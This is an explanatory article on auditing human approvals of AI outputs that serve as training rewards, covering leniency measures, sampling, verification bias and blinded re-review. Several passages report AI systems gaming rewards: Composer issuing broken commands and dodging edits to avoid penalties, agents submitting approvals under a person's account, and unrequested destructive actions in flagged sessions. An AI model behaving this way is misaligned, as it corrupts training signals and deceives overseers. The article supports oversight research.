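# Blinded re-review and gold audits of human approvals used as rewards

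## What a logged approval says about an AI output, and how leniency distorts it

Blinded re-review and gold audits check human approvals of AI outputs. Developers increasingly collect these approvals while people use a product, then train the next version of the AI system on them. Some people approve work they should have rejected, which rewards the system for bad work. Auditors estimate how often this happens by having a stricter or more expert person judge a sample of past outputs again, or by slipping test items with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work.

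### From approval to reward

A reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to an AI system's action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model under training, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the policy, to make high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. An approval label is a logged human approval (1) or rejection (0) of an AI output, used as a reward.

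Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

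Even this small scheme requires deciding what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that logs a rejection whenever the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who looks away to answer a colleague can therefore be recorded as rejecting the suggestion.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a larger application, to Cursor's coding model Composer. Cursor puts a version of the model in front of users and aggregates their responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours and draws on billions of tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes). This is Cursor's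 own account of its product, and it gives no formula for the reward. The reported results suggest which responses matter to Cursor. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays in place is a weaker form of approval than a click, because the user may not have looked at it. Cursor also trains on synthetic tasks, and used 25 times as many for the later Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

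Training follows the reward the software computes, even when it differs from what the designers intended. Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, who are trying to get something done and are less forgiving than a benchmark. That is reasonable where users notice the failure. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because the rate of edits dropped. A mistaken approval leaves no comparable trace, because it is logged as a 1, just as a deserved approval is.

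### Leniency, habit and the 97% figure

Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to approve outputs that the stated standard would reject. The standard is the developer's written description of acceptable work, which might require code to pass its tests and leave unrelated files alone. An output is good if it meets the standard and bad otherwise. Leniency is judged against this standard, regardless of the reviewer's motive.

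Habitual approval, meaning approval without examining the item, is one cause of leniency. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents, which can edit files and run commands on their own. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and the researchers suspect that the second figure is too low. They advise designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic have named "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability of human oversight.

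A reviewer can also be lenient while paying full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 reports it examines to prompts that show a command without showing what the command will do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, and reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal that code.

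The best-known figures on approval come from Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It had an interest in that interpretation, because the post announced that an automated classifier would take over this review by default. The post does not describe these approvals as training rewards, but the figures are evidence of how people behave when software asks for their approval.

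A 97% approval rate alone cannot show that a reviewer is lenient. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A reviewer who reads everything and rejects exactly those 30 approves 97% of commands, but so does a reviewer who rejects 30 at random and lets through about 29 of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), supports this. That post introduced the classifier and reported a 93% approval rate. Anthropic reports that in tests on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On a separate set of 52 actions that had overstepped the user's wishes, it missed 17%. If ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, even a very attentive user would approve nearly all of it.

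The gap between the rejection rates for commands (3%) and plans (39%) shows that Claude Code users are willing to say no. But a plan proposes how to do a whole task, so there is more in it to disagree with. Perhaps far more plans than commands deserve rejection, in which case a reviewer who was equally careful with both would produce both numbers. To distinguish this from leniency toward commands, someone has to know which commands were bad, as Anthropic did in a further experiment with planted commands.

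### Four measures of one reviewer

The table shows a made-up reviewer who has judged 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. In practice, nobody knows how many outputs are good or bad, so an audit is used to estimate those numbers.

| | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Rejected | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. Four other quantities describe the errors:

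- The false-approval share (φ) is the fraction of approved outputs that are bad. Here it is 100/860, or 11.6%.
- The false-approval rate (α) is the fraction of bad outputs that the reviewer approves. Here it is 100/200, or 50%.
- The false-rejection rate (β) is the fraction of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. Here it is 40/800, or 5%.
- Signal strength (J), also called Youden's index, is 1 − α − β. Here it is 1 − 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

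Signal strength, J, is the share of good outputs a reviewer approves minus the share of bad outputs they approve. A reviewer who approves 95% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones has a J of 0.45. A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer whose approvals are unrelated to quality has a J of 0, whether they approve everything or flip a coin.

φ and α have similar names and are easy to confuse, but their denominators differ. φ is the share of approvals that were undeserved, and α is the share of bad outputs that were approved. If the AI system improves so that only 100 of the next 1,000 outputs are bad, and the reviewer doesn't change, the reviewer approves 95% of the 900 good outputs (855) and half of the 100 bad ones (50). Of these 905 approvals, 50 are undeserved, so φ falls from 11.6% to 5.5%, while α stays at 50%. The approval rate rises to 90.5%, even though the reviewer's leniency hasn't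 changed.

If b is the share of outputs that are bad, the approval rate is (1 − β) − J × b, and φ is α × b divided by the approval rate. A log gives only the approval rate, which leaves one equation for three unknowns (α, β and b). φ is also a poor way to compare reviewers because it depends on b. A reviewer who handles harder tasks, where the system fails more often, will have a higher φ than an equally strict colleague with easy ones. φ is still the right number for a developer who wants to know how much of the approved work is bad, but judging the reviewer requires α and β, which are also the inputs to the formula for correcting reward labels.

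Keeping α constant in the second batch is an assumption. A better AI system may stop making obvious mistakes first, and the bad outputs that remain would then be harder to spot. In that case α would rise even though the reviewer had not changed.

Overall accuracy can't replace the two error rates. The reviewer in the table is right about 860 of 1,000 outputs (the approval rate is also 86%, by coincidence), while someone who approved all 1,000 unread would be right about 800. The difference is only six percentage points, but the second person's J is 0. *OSReward* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges that grade other AI systems on computer tasks. It plots each judge's accuracy on good and failed attempts separately and finds a large cluster of lenient judges that accept almost everything. Two-thirds of all their errors are approvals of unfinished tasks.

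The reviewer in the table has a 50% chance of accepting a bad suggestion, so under Jain's illustrative scheme showing one earns 0.25 on average, while showing nothing earns 0. Training would therefore push the model towards showing bad suggestions. With a stricter reviewer, whose α was 10%, the same suggestion would earn −0.15 on average, and the model would learn to withhold it.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze how J affects the whole course of training. They study GRPO, a common method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. They find that the average advantage of good answers over bad ones equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks, and a lower J mostly slows this down. If J is 0, training favors neither good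 nor bad answers. If J is negative, bad answers take over. The researchers tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on separate test problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

This reasoning, by which a reviewer with a J of 0.45 would delay training without spoiling it, assumes that every bad output has the same chance of approval. Human leniency is unlikely to be so even. Suppose that 100 of the 200 bad outputs in the table are polished and 100 are plainly broken, and that the reviewer approves 97 of the polished ones and 3 of the broken ones. Every number in the table stays the same, and so does J. But the reviewer now approves 97% of polished bad outputs and 95% of good outputs, so training on these approvals would favour the polished bad ones.

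In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how this kind of drift could reinforce itself. A tired person approves a plan because it reads fluently, and training treats the approval as success. The system then produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which people examine even less. The paper argues that this loop could occur but does not measure it.

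### Two kinds of audit

Blinded re-review checks decisions already in the log. The auditors sample outputs and give each one to a strict or expert re-reviewer, who judges it without knowing the original reviewer's verdict or identity. The auditors treat the second verdict as correct and call it the gold label, although the re-reviewer can be wrong too. Re-reviewing only approved outputs is enough to estimate φ. Estimating α and β also requires a sample of rejected outputs, because some of the bad outputs and some of the good ones were rejected.

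A planted item is an output with a known correct verdict that auditors slip into a reviewer's normal queue. The share of planted bad items that the reviewer approves estimates α, and the share of planted good items that the reviewer rejects estimates β. The auditors don't need a second opinion, but they must make items that resemble real work, because a reviewer may catch a crude fake and still miss the errors that the AI system actually makes. They cannot estimate φ from planted items alone, because they choose how many bad items to plant, and that number does not show how many bad outputs the system produces.

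## Drawing the sample from the approval log

Auditors first need a list of decisions that people actually made. Logs contain many entries that look like approvals even though nobody judged the item, and re-reviewing those entries can't show how lenient human reviewers are.

### Which entries are human approvals

Many of these entries come from standing permissions. A Claude Code user can write a rule that allows a kind of command in advance, and the agent then runs every matching command without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. According to Anthropic's engineering post, Claude Code also never asks for approval to use some tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files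 or search code.

The logs that Claude Code exports can be used to remove most of these entries. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* says that each permission decision carries a field recording its source, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the same field for Cowork. The values "config" and "hook" mean that the decision came from a settings file or a script, while "user_temporary" means that a person approved without making the permission permanent. The value "user_permanent" is harder to classify because it covers both the click that created the permanent permission and the commands that permission later let through. The audit should include only the click, since that was the human decision.

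Code review needs a different filter because a bot may merge a change that a person approved. On GitHub, a site where programmers host code, a pull request is a proposed change that a reviewer can approve and someone then merges into the project. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests involving five coding agents and found 54 merges by accounts they classed as automated. In 33 of these, a person had already reviewed the change and the bot only merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review, perhaps because a person had set the project to merge anything that passed its tests. Removing all 54 would discard 33 human approvals, so auditors should sample reviews regardless of who performed the merge.

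Account names are an imperfect guide to whether an approval came from a person. Chung and Hassan classed any account with "bot" in its name as an agent, which would misclassify a person called Talbot, although they found errors in only 0.36% of the cases they could check. Some automated accounts are registered as ordinary users. Since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, so an auditor has to know whether a project has turned it on.

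Many agent-written changes have no human approval to audit. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analyzed 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61%, review by agents alone for 23%, and human participation for 16%. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, rather than verdicts on the change.

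The researchers counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 61% includes any that a maintainer read and approved silently. The figure also depends on the choice of projects. People took part in about 30% of both agent-written and human-written pull requests where the researchers could compare the two in the same projects, so the study doesn't show that people neglect agents' code in particular. It still shows that a merge is a poor substitute for an approval label, because a developer who rewarded every merge could be rewarding changes that nobody had reviewed.

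An agent that approves through a person's account is the hardest case to detect. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied this at Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis software startup where Manji leads a three-person engineering team. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all through Manji's own GitHub account. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change before it entered the main branch, the shared version of the code. Manji compared GitHub's records of 786 merged pull requests with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, looking for the commands that submitted approvals.

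From 3 to 16 October 2026, after the company had begun to enforce the rule consistently, 263 pull requests entered the main branch, excluding routine bot updates. All 263 had a valid approval. For 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji.

Manji made some of those 71 decisions and asked an agent to pass them on, but left others to the agents and kept no record of which were which. Agents may also have been involved in the remaining 192. Manji had no transcripts from the other two engineers' computers, and one of them reported using agents to read the code and draft reviews. The study covers twelve weeks at one small company, the 263 pull requests come from only the last two weeks, and the agents used the author's own account. The study can't show how common the practice is, but it shows that a person's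 name on an approval is weak evidence that the person made it.

Auditors can put approvals of unknown origin in a separate group. If they counted these approvals as Manji's, they would blame Manji for errors an agent may have made, and if they deleted them, they would overlook labels that may still be used in training. These approvals should therefore count towards the φ of the training data but not towards any person's α or β.

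The list of human approvals from which the sample is drawn must include careless ones, because filtering out the quick approvals would remove much of the leniency that the audit is meant to measure. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review leave the same entry in the log.

### Keeping what the original reviewer saw

The re-reviewer has to judge the item as it was when the first reviewer approved it. If the code has changed since then, the second verdict may reflect a mistake that someone introduced or fixed later.

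Code can change very soon after approval. In the last three weeks of Manji's study, GitHub canceled 106 approvals because someone later changed the code. In 51 of these, the approved version was no longer in the pull request's history. GitHub records which version each approval refers to, but that is little help once the version is gone. It is safer to save a copy of the diff (the added and removed lines) at approval.

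The same code can also produce different test results later. One of Bashi AI's automated tests gave different results on different dates, so a re-reviewer who ran it a month later might have seen it pass when the original reviewer saw it fail. The saved record should therefore include the test results from the original review. It should also include the agent's conversation with the user, which Claude Code deletes from the user's computer after about 30 days.

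By default, Anthropic's exported logs don't fill this gap, because they leave out prompt text and command details. Even with those details switched on, the log cuts off any single value longer than 512 characters, so a re-reviewer could end up judging only the first few lines of a script that the original reviewer had seen in full.

A re-reviewer may also need material that the original reviewer never had. In the earlier example, the permission prompt showed only the script's name, setup.py, but a re-reviewer has to read the script to tell whether it was right to run it. Auditors should save both the script and the prompt exactly as it appeared. Re-reviewers need the script to judge the output, and the prompt helps explain why the original reviewer approved it.

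The time of each approval and its position in the session matter because people become less careful as a session goes on, as Anthropic found with planted commands. Claude Code numbers logged events, but the numbering starts again from 0 whenever the program restarts, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice. Sorting by time first avoids this. Claude Code can also record how long it waited for the user's decision. An approval after one second suggests habit, but the approved command may still have been harmless.

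### Simple random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every approval on the cleaned list has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad items in the sample is a direct estimate of φ. But small groups barely appear. If auditors draw 300 approvals from a list of 10,000, a reviewer who gave 100 of the 10,000 will contribute about three to the sample, which is too few to judge that reviewer.

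Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Grouping by reviewer ensures that the audit includes enough items from each person. Grouping by risk lets the auditors check more of the approvals that could do the most damage, such as commands that delete data. Grouping by session length is useful because habitual approval is more likely late in a long session.

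Auditors cannot stratify the sample by every feature at once. Twenty reviewers, two levels of risk and three session lengths would make 120 strata, and a sample of 300 would put only two or three items in each. Stratifying by the one or two features that matter most, and recording the others for later analysis, works better. Every stratum must contribute some items, because auditors cannot estimate the error rate of a group they did not examine.

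Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 approvals are routine and 1,000 are high-risk, and that the auditors re-review 150 of each:

| | Routine | High-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the log | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Re-reviewed | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Found bad | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Share found bad | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Sampling weight | 60 | 6.67 | |
| Estimated bad approvals in the log | 180 | 200 | 380 |

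In the sample, 33 of 300 approvals are bad, or 11%. This is much too high an estimate for the whole log, because half of the sample is high-risk but only a tenth of the log is. The sampling weight corrects for this. A routine approval had a 150 in 9,000, or 1 in 60, chance of entering the sample, so each sampled routine approval represents 60 in the log. Each sampled high-risk approval represents 6.67. The three bad routine approvals therefore represent 180, and the 30 bad high-risk ones represent 200. The total is 380 of 10,000, so the estimate of φ is 3.8%.

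The weights also make the estimate sensitive to each bad routine approval. Finding one more would have raised the estimate from 3.8% to 4.4%, while finding one more bad high-risk approval would have raised it only to 3.9%.

Stratification hardly improves the overall estimate in this example. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 1.1 percentage points with either method. Stratification does give the auditors a more precise estimate of the error rate among high-risk approvals, which is 20% here. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 30 high-risk approvals and estimate their error rate with a standard error of 7.3 points. The stratified sample includes 150 of them, which reduces the standard error to 3.3 points. A developer who only wants to know φ for the whole log could use a simple random sample and avoid the weights.

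### Why rejections belong in the sample

Re-reviewing only approvals gives φ but not α or β. The made-up reviewer in the earlier table, who approved 760 good outputs and 100 bad ones, has an α of 50% and a J of 0.45. A colleague could have the same approvals but 140 rejections that were all good outputs. The colleague would have approved every bad output, so α would be 100%, and rejected 140 of 900 good ones, so β would be 15.6%. J would be −0.16, so training on the colleague's labels would favor bad work. An audit of approvals could not distinguish the two reviewers, because φ is 11.6% for both.

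In medicine, verification bias is the distortion that arises when researchers check only some test results against the truth. The standard source is Begg and Greenes (1983, *Biometrics*), who warned that leaving out the unchecked cases "can seriously bias the estimates". They added that any correction has to assume something about how the checked cases were selected.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among those with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsy after a normal scan stands for 10 people. If the people who had biopsies are typical of others with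 the same scan result, weighting gives about 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, so the true detection rate is nearer 57%.

An abnormal scan corresponds to a rejection, and a missed cancer corresponds to a bad output that the reviewer approved. Doctors mostly check abnormal scans, which makes the scan look better at finding cancer than it is. Auditors of approval labels are more likely to check mostly approvals, which makes the reviewer look worse at catching bad outputs than they are. The auditors find many of the bad outputs that the reviewer approved but few of those the reviewer rejected, so α looks too high and β too low.

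The remedy is to draw a random sample of rejections as well and weight both samples. According to the title of the simulation study, such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives (cancers the scan missed). In the study's example, five biopsies revealed a missed cancer. With three, the estimated detection rate would have been 69% instead of 57%. Estimates of α are similarly unstable when re-reviewers find only a few bad approvals.

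Equal samples from each side don't solve the problem unless the auditors also apply the weights. Duma and colleagues used automatic rules to sort people's comments into categories, then checked the rules by hand on 800 comments, with equal numbers from each category that the rules had assigned. The rules had recognized 200 of the 207 comments about automated tools, or 96.6%. But the rules had put the other seven under human review, a category about nine times as large in the main dataset. With weights based on the size of each category, the 96.6% falls to roughly 86%. (The 61% of pull requests without a recorded review does not depend on these rules.)

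Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. In an approval log, the format alone can cause it. Claude Code's list of tool results includes only commands that ran, so an auditor who starts from that list will miss every rejection. The rejections appear in the list of permission decisions, which also marks cases where the user broke off as "user_abort". Users who break off have not necessarily judged the command to be bad, so these entries need separate treatment.

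Few researchers have checked both the approvals and the rejections that humans give AI work. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Merged, Not Measured*, for pull requests in which coding agents claimed to make software faster. Of the 30 merged changes they tested, 18 delivered the promised improvement. Of the 30 rejected changes, 23 ran and 6 delivered it. These results suggest that maintainers made mistakes in both directions, but they don't give the maintainers' α and β because neither sample is typical. The researchers chose merged changes that altered a test and rejected changes that reported a measurement.

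Approvals and rejections also need the same re-reviewers and the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when researchers check positive results with a better method than they use for negative ones. An audit that sent approvals to an expert and rejections to a quick automated check would risk a similar error.

### What flagged sessions can show

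Even φ is reliable only if the auditors select approvals at random, either from the whole log or within strata. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that in medicine, the share of positive test results that are correct remains unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result, but becomes unreliable if the decision also depends on other information about the patient. Selecting approvals because of customer complaints or safety alerts makes φ unreliable in the same way, because those approvals are more likely to be bad.

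Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with its automated classifier illustrates the problem. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where the classifier made the decisions.

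The 6.3% is a share of flagged sessions, each of which may contain many approvals, and not an estimate of φ. The pipeline presumably flagged sessions because they looked dangerous, so the share among all manual sessions is probably much lower. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged, what happened in the rest, or whether a person saw each harmful action before it ran. Many users have standing rules, so some of these actions may have run without a prompt.

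The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% is also hard to interpret. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 of each contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all of those. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones in total, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both kinds of session were equally dangerous. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, but that would not rule out this explanation, because flagging more harmless sessions lowers the share at every level. People who choose manual approval may also work on different tasks.

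The figures show that serious, unrequested harm occurred in sessions with manual approval, and flagged sessions are a good source of examples. Auditors can include them without distorting the estimate by treating them as a separate stratum and also drawing a random sample of unflagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions, the flagged ones would add only 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate of serious harm, and that rate would depend almost entirely on the 99% that Anthropic did not examine.

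## Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer

If re-reviewers know the first verdict on an item, some will follow it instead of forming their own view, and others may go looking for faults. Either way, the number of disagreements becomes a poor measure of leniency. Auditors therefore remove anything that reveals the first verdict or makes one answer seem more likely.

### What to hide

| What the re-reviewer might learn | Bias it can cause | How to hide it |
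|---|---|---|
| The first verdict | Anchoring | End the record just before the decision |
| The original reviewer's name | Deference or rivalry | Remove names and job titles |
| The model or author | Trust or suspicion based on reputation | Remove model and account names |
| What happened later | Hindsight | Remove later bug reports, complaints and fixes |
| That the original reviewers approved every item | Expecting good work, or hunting for mistakes | Mix in rejected and known-good items |

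In anchoring, a person's judgment drifts towards an answer they have already seen. Editage's *Biases in Peer Review* describes an experiment in which inexperienced reviewers underrated papers when they knew of an earlier rejection. The experiment covered only 19 papers, and Editage, which sells editing services to researchers, reports it second-hand.

The second reviewer can infer the first verdict from later events even if the field containing it is deleted. In a Claude Code session, output follows an approved command but not a rejected one, and GitHub shows whether a pull request was merged. Ending the record just before the decision removes both clues.

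The first reviewer's name matters because people defer to senior colleagues. In British breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms from one Scottish service, where the second reader could look up the first reader's identity and opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The researchers had no record of who had looked, so they could not confirm that deference was the cause. Audit software should not let second reviewers look up the first reviewer's identity or verdict, or should at least log each time they do.

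A re-reviewer may also check an output less carefully if it comes from a model they trust. Scores from automated checkers can have a similar effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the ranked list of possible matches from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent more time on the prints ranked higher in the shuffled list. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* discusses hiding the computer's score and shuffling the list for this reason, but calls for more research on the effects.

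*Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* (Felthous, Wettstein and Nassif, 2025) lists hindsight among the biases of peer reviewers. Suppose a user checks that a backup exists and then lets an agent delete some old files, but the backup later turns out to be corrupt. A re-reviewer who knows about the lost data may call the approval careless, even though it was reasonable at the time.

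Later outcomes can still help show whether an output was bad, so re-reviewers can look at them after recording a verdict. But rejected commands have no outcomes, so re-reviewers who revised their verdicts based on outcomes would check approvals more thoroughly than rejections.

### Mixing in rejected and known-good items

If re-reviewers know that every item was approved, they may expect nearly all of them to be good. They may also assume that the audit was commissioned because something was wrong, and feel obliged to find mistakes.

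A 2023 test of firearms examiners shows how such expectations can mislead people. The examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun, and none of the four matched. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that 19.2% of the answers were false matches, excluding answers about one bullet from an obviously different type of gun. Some participants had assumed there had to be a match. Others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy, so the expectation does not account for all the false matches.

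To hide the first verdict, the auditors mix the approvals with rejected items and known-good items, which are outputs that earlier checks confirmed to be good. An audit might combine 200 approvals, 100 rejections and 50 known-good items in random order. The auditors tell the re-reviewers that the set is mixed, but not in what proportion. The rejections add no work if the audit already samples them. The known-good items are extra, and the auditors leave them out when calculating φ.

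*Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments with a similar method. Participants compared a print from a crime scene with a lineup of the suspect's print and other people's prints, instead of with the suspect's print alone. With novices, the lineup neutralized the effect of information about the case. Using lineups only for the second check also reduced incorrect matches.

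### How much blinding changes the verdicts

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of firearms examiners' real cases, found the largest difference. Pairs of examiners disagreed about 42.3% of conclusions when the second examiner could not see the first one's conclusion, and 12.5% when they could. An audit that revealed the first verdict would have found less than a third as many disagreements as a blinded one.

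Scurich and Albright, who want laboratories to abandon non-blind checks, point out that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. They note that nobody knew the correct answers in these cases. The study therefore shows that blinded examiners were more independent, but not that they were more accurate.

Breast screening provides better evidence on accuracy, because researchers can learn which women had cancer. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centers in England. For 34.2% of the women, the screening software hid the first reader's opinion from the second. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group made the final decision.

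When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. Blinding made almost no difference when the first reader had not recalled her. For women at their first screening, the researchers estimated that the second reader would recall 2.33% when blinded and 2.32% when not.

A recall corresponds to a rejection, so the English results suggest that seeing a rejection sways people more than seeing an approval. This may be because first readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns little from seeing that the first found nothing. A reviewer would likewise learn little from seeing an approval in a log where 97% of verdicts are approvals.

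In England, screening found about the same share of cancers with blinding (82.4%) as without it (82.6%). With blinding, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% without it. But first readers also recalled fewer women at centers where the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier verdict to copy. The centers that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or different patients.

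Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study that found a larger benefit. The screening program in that study recalled every woman about whom the two readers disagreed. It found 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without, while false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. This suggests that Dutch second readers who could see the first opinion sometimes missed a cancer because the first reader had found nothing. Re-reviewers in an approval audit would make the same kind of mistake if they endorsed a bad output because someone had already approved it.

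Two fingerprint studies suggest the opposite. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 experts the same six comparisons. They told 16 of them that the conclusions on an accompanying worksheet came from an internationally recognized expert, and told 12 that they came from a trained examiner. The other 15 saw no conclusions. The experts who saw conclusions were more reluctant to declare a match and made fewer errors than those who saw none. Among 86 medical students who did the same task, the suggested conclusions had a stronger effect and tended to cause errors.

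In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), examiners checked matches that other examiners had reported. They confirmed 94.2% of the correct matches under ordinary conditions, but 73.0% when they saw two earlier conclusions. The two conditions used different sets of prints, so the second set may have been harder. The examiners in the ordinary condition may also have known one earlier conclusion, in which case neither group was blind.

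Seeing the first verdict can therefore make reviewers suspicious as well as deferential, so auditors cannot assume that a non-blind audit always underestimates φ. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still lists the effect of context on fingerprint examiners as needing more research.

Auditors can measure how seeing the first verdict affects their own re-reviewers by revealing it for a random 100 of 400 items and comparing the disagreement rate on those items with the rate on the other 300. Random selection avoids the English study's problem of comparing different centers. The auditors should exclude the 100 items with revealed verdicts from their estimates of α, β and φ.

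### What the re-reviewer must still see

Blinding should not remove any of the evidence the original reviewer had. Suppose a user moves a login check to another file and asks an agent to delete the old copy. A re-reviewer who can't see this context would mistake the deletion for a serious security error and reject good work, and the original reviewer would wrongly appear lenient.

Auditors should remove only information that has no bearing on whether the output meets the standard. Irrelevant details can sway even experts. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes a test in which five fingerprint experts unknowingly re-examined matches from their own old cases. They were given different information about the case, and most changed their minds.

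The agent's explanation of its work is harder to classify. It may contain facts that the re-reviewer needs, but it may also have persuaded the original reviewer to approve bad work. Since the original reviewer saw it, the re-reviewer should see it too and check its claims against the output.

A re-reviewer given more time or better tools, such as an hour and a debugger, will find faults that nobody could have noticed in a short permission prompt. Their rejections then reflect how hard the faults were to find as well as how lenient the original reviewer was.

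Auditors can separate the two by having re-reviewers judge each item in two rounds. In the first round, they see only what the original reviewer saw, have a similar amount of time, and record a verdict they cannot change. In the second, they get the full script, the tools, and as much time as they need.

Suppose re-reviewers judge 100 randomly chosen approvals and reject 8 in the first round. In the second round, they confirm that 7 of those are bad and find 5 more bad outputs, so φ is 12%. The original reviewers could have caught 7 of the 12 with the evidence they had. The other 5 suggest that the prompt showed too little or that the reviewers had too little time. All 12 matter for correcting the rewards, because training on these labels rewards hidden faults as well as obvious ones.

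### Peers, strict reviewers and experts

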